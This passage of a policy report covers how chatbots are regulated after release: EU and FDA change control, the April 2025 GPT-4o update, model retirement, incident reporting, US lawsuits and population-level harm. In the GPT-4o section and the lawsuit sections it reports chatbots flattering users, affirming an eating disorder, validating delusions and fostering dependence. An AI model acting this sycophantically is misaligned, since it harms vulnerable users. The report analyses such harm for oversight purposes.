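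Supporters of New York's law think the danger to children justifies broad wording. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, cited a teenager's suicide when the Assembly passed the bill unanimously. Opponents fear losing useful products. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would cover homework tutors and accessibility tools. The final law exempts some narrow tools but does not clearly exempt tutoring, and a tutoring chatbot that implied a professional relationship with its pupil could break the second rule on the list.

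Keeping children off chatbots may also hurt those who use them for support. Bennett School cites figures showing that 16,522 people in England had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment. In 2025, Newsom vetoed California's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of specified harms. He argued that young people can't prepare for a future full of AI if the state stops them using it. Connecticut has since adopted a similar test, according to Tobey and colleagues, and its listed harms include offering mental health services. Almost any general-purpose chatbot can do that, so a cautious company might exclude minors in Connecticut.

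SB 1119 creates a milder version of the same incentive, because a company that bars children in California avoids the audits, parental controls and design limits, though it still has to check ages and explain publicly how it does so. If the largest companies barred children, teenagers would lose help with algebra as well as companionship, and some would probably move to a smaller app that doesn't check ages.

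## Controlling changes after release

A chatbot that complies with New York's new law in January could break it by March, because the provider can replace the model without changing the product's name. Approval before sale works only if people are still using the product that was assessed. The bank can easily meet that condition. It gives its scoring model a version number, files test results under that number and repeats the tests before switching to a model trained on newer loans. Until it switches, the same application always gets the same score.

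Regulators expect software to change. In the EU and the United States, they consider how far a new version departs from one already assessed.

### When an update needs a new assessment

The EU AI Act draws the line at a "substantial modification". For a high-risk system, the procedure has four steps:

1. Before sale, the provider checks the system against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment and records any changes it already plans.
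2. When someone later changes the system, they check whether the assessment foresaw that change. If it did, they can go ahead.
3. If it did not, they work out whether the change affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.
4. If it does either, the law treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment. An outside company that made the change becomes the provider.

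Providers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most uses in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which shows the text from before the omnibus law. If a system keeps learning after sale, the effects of that learning don't count as a substantial modification under the Commission's *Recital 128*, as long as the provider determined and assessed them in advance.

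*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the rule to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, and adds attendance records and video analysis, that is probably a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, which could change how accurate it is for different groups, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist without touching the code. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Whether a change counts as substantial depends partly on how broadly the provider wrote the original assessment, so providers have a reason to foresee as many changes as possible.

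Schnurr also points out that general-purpose systems usually have no conformity assessment to compare an update with. If the Commission's draft guidelines make a broadly marketed chatbot high-risk, it will get an assessment, but the provider would have to compare every update with that assessment for every listed use.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets a device maker get future changes approved along with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. According to Covington, the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, and Congress later wrote them into law. Suppose a company sells an app that checks photographs of moles and wants to retrain it when new phone cameras come out. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance that the agency reissued in 2025, sets out what the company should do:

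1. It describes each planned change, here retraining on images from new cameras.
2. It writes a protocol covering the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the app, the pass marks, and how it will release the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests will control the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application. Once the agency has authorised it, the company can release any update that follows the plan without applying again.

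If the retrained app misses a pass mark, the company can't release it under the plan, and selling a device that departs from the plan generally breaks the law. In *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, a presentation for the FDA, Paulsen (2024) explains that suitable changes are specific, testable and within the device's intended use. The company must also consider the combined effect of all the changes.

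This works well for the mole app because its maker knows what will change and what a good result looks like. A planned change such as "make the assistant more helpful" is neither specific nor easy to test. Even for generative medical devices, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that makers may struggle to specify changes to models, prompts and information sources in advance.

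### Three ways a chatbot escapes these procedures

A provider can retrain a model after release. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name. None needed a regulator's approval, because the FDA doesn't treat ChatGPT as a device and the EU's high-risk rules don't apply yet. A provider can also rewrite the standing instructions it gives the model, which may take only hours. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people can also make a released model more capable by building tools and software around it, in ways its developer may not have found before release.

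A supplier can update a model inside someone else's product. Suppose a small company sells a symptom checker that runs on a model it rents from a larger company. If the larger company replaces that model, the symptom checker's own code stays the same, and its maker may learn of the change only when patients start getting different advice.

Stored memory can alter a chatbot's behaviour for one user without a new release. The model itself usually stays fixed, but it reads different notes for each person. A test on a new account therefore reveals little about how the chatbot will behave on an account with two years of notes. The EU's exception for systems that keep learning fits this case badly, because a provider can declare in advance that its chatbot will store notes but can't assess what they will contain.

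### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change can pass a company's checks and still be harmful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty update that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

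The company ran four kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Expert testers | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
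| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The testers who had doubts were more concerned about tone and style and did not report sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the update despite the testers' doubts because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

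The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it made no announcement in advance. Over the weekend, staff monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. ChatGPT was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

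In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The trial before release also relied on people's immediate reactions, so sycophancy counted as a success.

A predetermined change control plan would not have stopped this update if its pass marks had come from the same tests. The FDA's requirement to assess changes together would have directed attention to their combined effect, but OpenAI would still have needed a way to measure sycophancy. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when test results are good, and to announce even subtle updates.

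Monitoring after release worked quickly, but the task was easy because many of the bad replies were recognisable on sight. A weekend of monitoring would probably not detect an update that made people slightly less inclined to phone their friends.

### Withdrawing a model people are attached to

The usual remedy for a faulty product is to withdraw it. But when a developer replaces a chatbot model, someone who has talked to it every evening may feel that the new one is a stranger, whereas a driver whose car goes back for new brakes gets the same car back.

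OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, following requests from paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model. Others had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for pleasing people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

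On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February, this time permanently. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The figure also understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored access only for paying subscribers.

The protests show that many people minded the withdrawal, but they don't measure how much distress it caused or how long that distress lasted. The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides better evidence. Participants' sadness at parting from a chatbot grew mainly when they were about to lose access.

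OpenAI may still have been right to withdraw GPT-4o. In Moore and colleagues' tests, it endorsed or encouraged delusions far more often than a newer model, so some of the people most upset by its removal may also have benefited most from it. But a regulator ordering a company to withdraw a chatbot has to consider the harm that withdrawal itself can do, which rarely arises with a scoring model.

OpenAI was more accommodating to institutional customers than to ordinary subscribers, who had 15 days' notice before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers institutions some older models for a limited transition period, and developers could still use GPT-4o after its removal from ChatGPT.

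### Less certainty before release, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices raises the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could regularly repeat its original tests against fixed pass marks. Clinicians could review samples of real conversations. The maker could also watch for drift, a decline in performance that may come from changes in the patients, data or model.

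Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours accepting less testing before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study done months before launch covers only one version of a product and one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Testing can also miss rare failures, since even 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The GPT-4o case supports the argument too, because real use exposed problems that the tests had missed.

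Lenz is more sceptical. The FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices, but in her experience has been reluctant to make them. Its quality rules require new checks when a maker changes the design, but drift can occur without a design change. Another objection is that patients bear the extra risk while the evidence is collected. The trade also depends on the agency being willing to withdraw a device that performs badly, which becomes harder once patients rely on it.

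The trade seems reasonable where failures show up quickly and do little lasting damage. It is much harder to justify for a chatbot that adjusts insulin, because a failure that monitoring detects could be a death. In either case, the maker and the FDA should agree before release on which results would lead to withdrawal.

The paper also asks how device makers should handle their suppliers' updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for handling changes range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A maker could negotiate a contract that guarantees notice, or keep using one fixed version of the model. Suppliers could also file confidential information about their models with the FDA, including commitments to announce updates. That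 scheme would be voluntary, and a small device maker has little power to demand anything from a company like OpenAI. The FDA could help by making such commitments a condition of authorising the device, if it has the legal power.

Innolitics has proposed repeating a device's tests every night to catch unannounced changes. This would detect large changes well. If a device fails 1% of 1,000 nightly tests, the maker expects about ten failures, and a rise to 20 would stand out. But if the failure rate doubled from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, the maker would see one failure every 50 nights instead of every 100, and could take years to notice.

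### What adequate change control would need

A general-purpose chatbot needs at least five protections against harmful changes. The largest providers already offer parts of them, mostly to developers.

| Measure | What major providers do |
|---|---|
| Pinned versions, which stay fixed until the customer changes them | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let developers choose a specific version, but people using the apps depend on the company's menu |
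| Notice of changes | OpenAI has promised to announce updates to ChatGPT; Anthropic has promised developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model |
| Repeated tests on long conversations | OpenAI and Anthropic have published results for long conversations about self-harm |
| Staged release | OpenAI tries updates on a small group first and has promised an opt-in trial phase for some; Google releases some models as previews |
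| A plan for retirement | OpenAI gives institutional customers a transition period; Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the models it retires, though not to keep them available |

Pinning a version also preserves its faults, so a provider must be able to override the pin when it finds a serious one. A pinned model's behaviour can still change. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that infrastructure faults had made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks, although it had not changed the models. Its tests had missed much of what users were complaining about. Providers therefore need to keep testing the whole product, including accounts with long histories and stored notes.

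Staged release needs more time than OpenAI gave it in April 2025, when a model went from a small trial to every user in two days. Keeping a random group of users on the old version for a month or two would let a company compare how the two groups fare, and might reveal dependence or withdrawal from friends that do not show up in early ratings. Some users would wait longer for improvements, so urgent safety fixes should be exempt.

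Retiring a model needs the most work. A provider could announce the date months ahead, let people try the replacement while the old model is still available, and refer anyone who is struggling to a person who can help. These steps would make the change less abrupt, though nobody has yet tested whether they reduce distress.

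## Reporting incidents and assigning responsibility for harm

Even a carefully tested and updated product will sometimes hurt people. When a hospital infusion pump runs too fast and gives a patient an overdose, the nurse knows what happened and when. The pump's log records the fault, the hospital reports it, and the manufacturer can check other pumps for the same problem. If the patient sues, her lawyer can rely on the same facts. Rules on incident reporting and liability mostly assume cases like this, in which a person's injury can be traced to a malfunction on a known date.

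Some harm from chatbots fits that model. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If he can prove it, a court could treat the advice much as it would treat bad advice from a clinic. The model fits less well when someone deteriorates over months of conversation.

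### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident to the national authority once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. *Article 73* (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows at most 15 days from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, or ten days if someone has died.

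The Act doesn't define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as described in the technical documentation. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticised many of the definition's terms as vague.

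Suppose a man in Lille talks to a general-purpose chatbot most evenings for seven months and sends it about 6,000 messages. He comes to believe that his colleagues are spying on him, stops going to work and spends three weeks in a psychiatric ward. The chatbot mostly sympathises and helps him interpret things his colleagues have said, but no reply endorses the belief outright.

His illness is serious enough to qualify under the guidance, which counts conditions that require a hospital stay and psychological diseases that impair day-to-day functioning. It is less clear that there was an incident, because the chatbot was as agreeable in the seventh month as on the first evening and so never deviated from its usual behavior. The best argument for reporting is the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the Commission wants to follow where possible.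 That definition includes a "series of events", so the 6,000 messages could together make up one incident. The Commission could remove the doubt by adding a similar example to the final guidance.

The guidance defines causation fairly broadly. The test is whether the harm would probably have happened without the system, and indirect causes count. But each of its examples involves an identifiable wrong result that a person or organisation then acts on, such as a misread scan that misleads a doctor. The guidance also excludes harm that results from users' errors or unexpected use. A provider might try to rely on that exclusion, though it could hardly call long personal conversations unexpected if it sells the product for any purpose.

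### Who would report it, and when

A hospital that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. The man in Lille has no deployer to do this, so the provider will learn of his illness only if he, his family or his doctor gets in touch, or if its own monitoring connects his messages with what happened to him. If the ward admits him on 1 March and his sister sends the company his transcripts on 20 March, the provider would have at most 15 days from then, until 4 April, to report the incident. That period may never start if she doesn't send them.

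Article 73 doesn't apply yet either. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, the duty to report starts with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest, and the guidance is still a draft. The man's conversations weren't a listed use, but his chatbot might still be covered if the Commission keeps its view that broadly marketed chatbots are high-risk, because the duty applies to the system and not to a particular use of it.

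The separate track for models with systemic risk is more promising. Under Article 55, their providers must already report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, describes a template that expressly includes serious harm to mental health, with a deadline of 15 days. The provider must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident. This route would suit the Lille man's case if his chatbot ran on one of the largest models, but it too depends on the provider finding out about the harm.

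Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes. The guidance mentions software updates and changes to log files. A hospital can keep a faulty pump for inspection, but the chatbot company may have replaced the model twice by the time the sister writes. To reconstruct what happened, the company would need the old model, its standing instructions and the notes it had stored about the man at the time.

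### The leading US cases

In the United States, most arguments about responsibility have come from lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months. She also sued the company's founders and Google. Lawyers for families in later cases call it the first US wrongful death suit against an AI company.

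Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no one intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November, saying that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke the company's terms of use.

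On 3 February 2026, a judge brought the Raines' case together with eleven others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* and paused them all until a trial judge could take over (Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026)). The Raines had opposed this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, summarises the plaintiffs' petition and notes that the petition is partisan. Five of the petition's eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. More suits have followed, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* shows that in late 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

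| Case | Main allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The design of a companion app led to a boy's death | A judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | The design of ChatGPT led to a boy's death | Part of the coordinated cases in San Francisco; no verdict |
| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack | OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit |
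| Eight states against OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about safety | Filed on 14 October 2026 |

No US court appears to have found, after hearing evidence, that a chatbot caused a death. The judge in Garcia's case ruled before hearing any evidence, at a stage when judges must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide whether they would support a claim.

### Product, service or speech

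In US law, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but a person injured by a service usually has to prove negligence. Ideas and information get the most protection from liability. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who had needed liver transplants after using an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in a 2021 case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

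A chatbot could fall on either side of that line. Advice about mushrooms is information, whether it comes from a book or from ChatGPT. But ChatGPT can also remember a user's worries and change its tone to suit her, which an encyclopedia can't. In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. This division is sensible but hard to apply to sycophancy, which is both a tendency the company trained into the model and a feature of what the model writes.

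The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech but declined to hold that the output was speech, and the settlement left that question open. It has come up again in the Florida State University case, where a widow has told a federal court that free speech can't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

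### A defect without a wrong answer

Product defect law handles harm well even when no single bad reply caused it. In the petition that the Superior Court of California granted, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fostered dependence through its memory for intimate details, imitation of empathy, sycophancy, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability. A jury could find these design features defective in combination without identifying the message where things went wrong.

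California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article. It is an awkward test for chatbots, which are so new that consumers' expectations are still forming. Under the second, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

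The second test will depend heavily on evidence about safer designs. A newer OpenAI model did far better than GPT-4o in Moore and colleagues' tests, so a safer chatbot is clearly possible, but this doesn't show that OpenAI could have built one in 2024. California's courts have accepted evidence of later improvements in strict liability cases since 1974, which should help the plaintiffs. OpenAI can answer that some features the plaintiffs criticise, such as memory, can also protect users.

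### Causation and the user's own choices

A plaintiff in California has to show that the product was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause. That standard suits cases of suicide and psychosis, which usually have several causes. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases also have unusually good records. People who claim that a chemical made them ill can rarely show how much they breathed in, whereas the man in Lille could produce all 6,000 messages with their dates, provided nobody had deleted them. A psychiatrist could compare the messages with his medical history to see when the belief first appeared and how the chatbot responded to it.

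The transcripts don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In cases about toxic substances, courts often use statistics. If exposure multiplies the rate of an illness by *R*, it caused the illness in roughly (*R* − 1)/*R* of exposed patients. Suppose that 2 in 100,000 people like this man would enter hospital with delusions in a given year, and that heavy chatbot use raises this to 3. Then *R* is 1.5, and the chatbot caused one case in three. A civil court generally requires proof that the chatbot more likely than not caused the harm, so with no other evidence all three patients would lose, including the one it had harmed. The trials of sustained use have measured average effects over a few weeks and can't be used to estimate *R* reliably.

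The user's choices also make it harder to assign responsibility. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, but many now make exceptions, for example where the defendant could have foreseen it. A company that screens messages for self-harm can hardly claim that it never foresaw the risk. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which makes that claim even harder to defend for later deaths. California also reduces damages in proportion to the user's fault instead of denying them. If a jury set the damages at $1 million and the user's share of the fault at 30%, the company would pay $700,000.

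In cases of violence against other people, the victim may never have used the chatbot. One of the San Francisco cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. A separate federal suit on behalf of the son's estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that this suit can also go ahead. Nobody can blame Adams for how her son used ChatGPT, but OpenAI could argue that his crime, not its product, caused her death. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

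### Consumer law without new categories

State attorneys general have avoided several of these questions by suing mainly under consumer protection laws that long predate chatbots. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and they present sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of building dependence. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

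OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The states' claims are all still allegations.

A deception claim typically requires a statement that matters to consumers and is likely to mislead them. To support one, a state can compare what OpenAI told parents with what the company's own tests showed and its staff reported. The state doesn't have to establish that ChatGPT is a product, or that a particular reply was defective or caused a particular death. It also doesn't have to classify ChatGPT as a companion, a medical device or a search engine.

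The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar federal law. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena can force a company to hand over records of incidents that no reporting rule required it to disclose, though it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

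These cases are strong evidence that general law can reach chatbots, but weaker evidence that it is enough. A deception claim depends on what the company has said, so a company could reduce its exposure by promising less without changing the product. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it then faces the problem of proving harm again, because it has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

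Such cases also tend to end in settlements. In August, Meta resolved claims from nearly every state by agreeing to an $18 billion settlement and new safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram. A settlement with OpenAI could change how ChatGPT works, but it would not bind the maker of a small companion app. OpenAI has itself called for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company".

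### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has answered some of the questions that US courts are still considering. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product even when people use it over the internet. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", which would have left out products released on that day. The EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December.

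Products that went on sale before the new directive applies, including ChatGPT, stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. However, the new directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the time of the modification, even if the modification is a software update. Where no more specific safety rule applies, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or creates a new hazard. Lawyers will probably argue over whether each new model meets that test.

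The directive covers psychological harm only if it is "medically recognised". The preamble adds that the damage must be medically certified, affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. The man in Lille would qualify, but the woman who stopped seeing her friend would not, nor would someone dependent on a chatbot but without a diagnosis. The directive also does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so the applicant whom a bank wrongly refused would have to use other laws.

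A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
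- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions, but the man in Lille would still be in a much better position than under the old rules. He would not have to explain how the model works, and he could ask for the company's tests of long conversations. The company could not rely on a warning alone, because under the directive a warning does not make a defective product safe. The company would also remain responsible for defects introduced by its own updates. A court could reduce the man's compensation if he was partly at fault, but not because of a third party's acts.

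The main uncertainty is the horseradish problem. The preamble says that information is not a product, so a company could argue that its software worked perfectly and supplied bad information. That argument seems weak where the complaint is about memory and a trained tendency to agree, and stronger where someone followed a single piece of wrong advice. The directive may therefore suit the man in Lille better than the Florida pastor, even though the pastor's case looks more like the traditional kind.

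### What fails and what holds

Of its three tasks, the inherited model is worst at detecting harm. A provider could follow the EU's reporting rules exactly and never report the case of the man in Lille, because the rules apply only once someone has recognised an incident and told the company. Medicine has a better procedure for this kind of harm. Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of suspected side effects from patients as well as doctors, and nobody has to prove that the drug was responsible. A similar scheme for chatbots could accept reports from families and psychiatric wards, including which model the person used and for how long. It would attract some mistaken reports, as Yellow Card does, but it would not depend on the provider choosing to investigate. The reports would also help in court, since the EU's presumption about typical damage relies mainly on similar cases.

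Causation is easier to prove than one might expect when the harm is severe and the transcripts survive. It cannot be proved when a chatbot slightly raises a risk that many people already face, because no individual can show that she is one of the people it harmed. Fault poses the least difficulty because neither product liability nor consumer law requires proof of a specific wrong answer. Product liability can treat a whole design as defective, and consumer law can penalize a false promise without examining any conversation.

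None of these laws would give the woman with the cancelled dinners a claim, and perhaps none should, since courts don't compensate people for drifting away from a friend. But if a chatbot had the same effect on a million users, the total loss would be considerable, yet there would still be no incident to report and nobody would have a claim.

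## Measuring effects on a whole population

Complaints, incident reports and lawsuits reveal harm one person at a time. A regulator who relies on them assumes that a product's total harm is the sum of the harms to individuals, and that each of those harms is large enough for someone to notice. That assumption is roughly true of a faulty infusion pump, but it can fail for a chatbot with a billion users, even if every report is accurate.

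### Three ways the sum goes wrong

The simplest problem is a rare harm multiplied by many users. If a chatbot with 1.2 billion users seriously harmed one in a million each year, it would have 1,200 victims a year. Each victim would notice the harm, but a doctor might never see two such cases. The assumption still holds here, because adding up individual harms gives the right total if someone collects the cases.

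When every user shifts slightly in the same direction, the effect is harder to detect. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation. If using a chatbot raised every user's loneliness by that much, hardly anyone would feel the difference. But if loneliness follows a bell curve, the share of users more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%. Among 1.2 billion users, that is about 7 million more very lonely people, none of whom could show that the chatbot was responsible.

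The third problem is that many people may rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, only one good borrower in 100,000 is refused by all five. If they all use one model and the same data, one in ten is refused by all five and can't get a loan anywhere. A regulator who added up the wrong refusals would see no difference, because the total is the same in both cases.

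When many people rely on the same model, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Shared errors are likely to fall on the same people. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a research review, cites work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the best one available.

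### Rare crises among 1.2 billion users

The best-known figures on rare crises come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer calculated that the first figure represented 560,000 people. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer rates. If the old rates still hold, today's 1.2 billion weekly users include 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, with some people in both groups.

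These numbers are rough. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change such low rates considerably, and that it has to accept some false alarms from its software to find enough of the real cases. If the software wrongly flagged just one in 2,000 users who were well, false alarms would account for 600,000 of the 840,000 people.

Neither figure shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill or suicidal. Any product with a billion users will have many users in crisis. In US government surveys, more than 1% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. Some of the 1.8 million may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already desperate, and it may have helped them. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT.

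With this many people, the quality of the replies matters a great deal. If one in a hundred of the 1.8 million received a dangerous reply, that would be 18,000 people a week.

Collections of individual cases can show what a harm looks like but not how common it is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm to mental health, 95 of them first-hand. Many described delusional beliefs that the chatbot seemed to validate, along with intensive use and serious consequences at work or at home. The people who reported these cases had chosen to come forward, so they may not be representative of chatbot users as a whole.

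*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows how to connect the two kinds of data by fixing the question in advance. The population is all conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of them, per calendar year, the AI encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The answer would be a rate that a regulator could compare from year to year, but only the providers currently have the conversations needed to calculate it.

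### Why a trial would need 128 million people

Suppose a serious outcome, such as a particular kind of psychiatric emergency, affects 10 in 100,000 people a year, and using a chatbot raises the rate by 5%, to 10.5 in 100,000. That is one extra case a year for every 200,000 users, or 6,000 among 1.2 billion users.

A randomised trial could in principle detect this by giving one group the chatbot and keeping it from another for a year. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For rare outcomes, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

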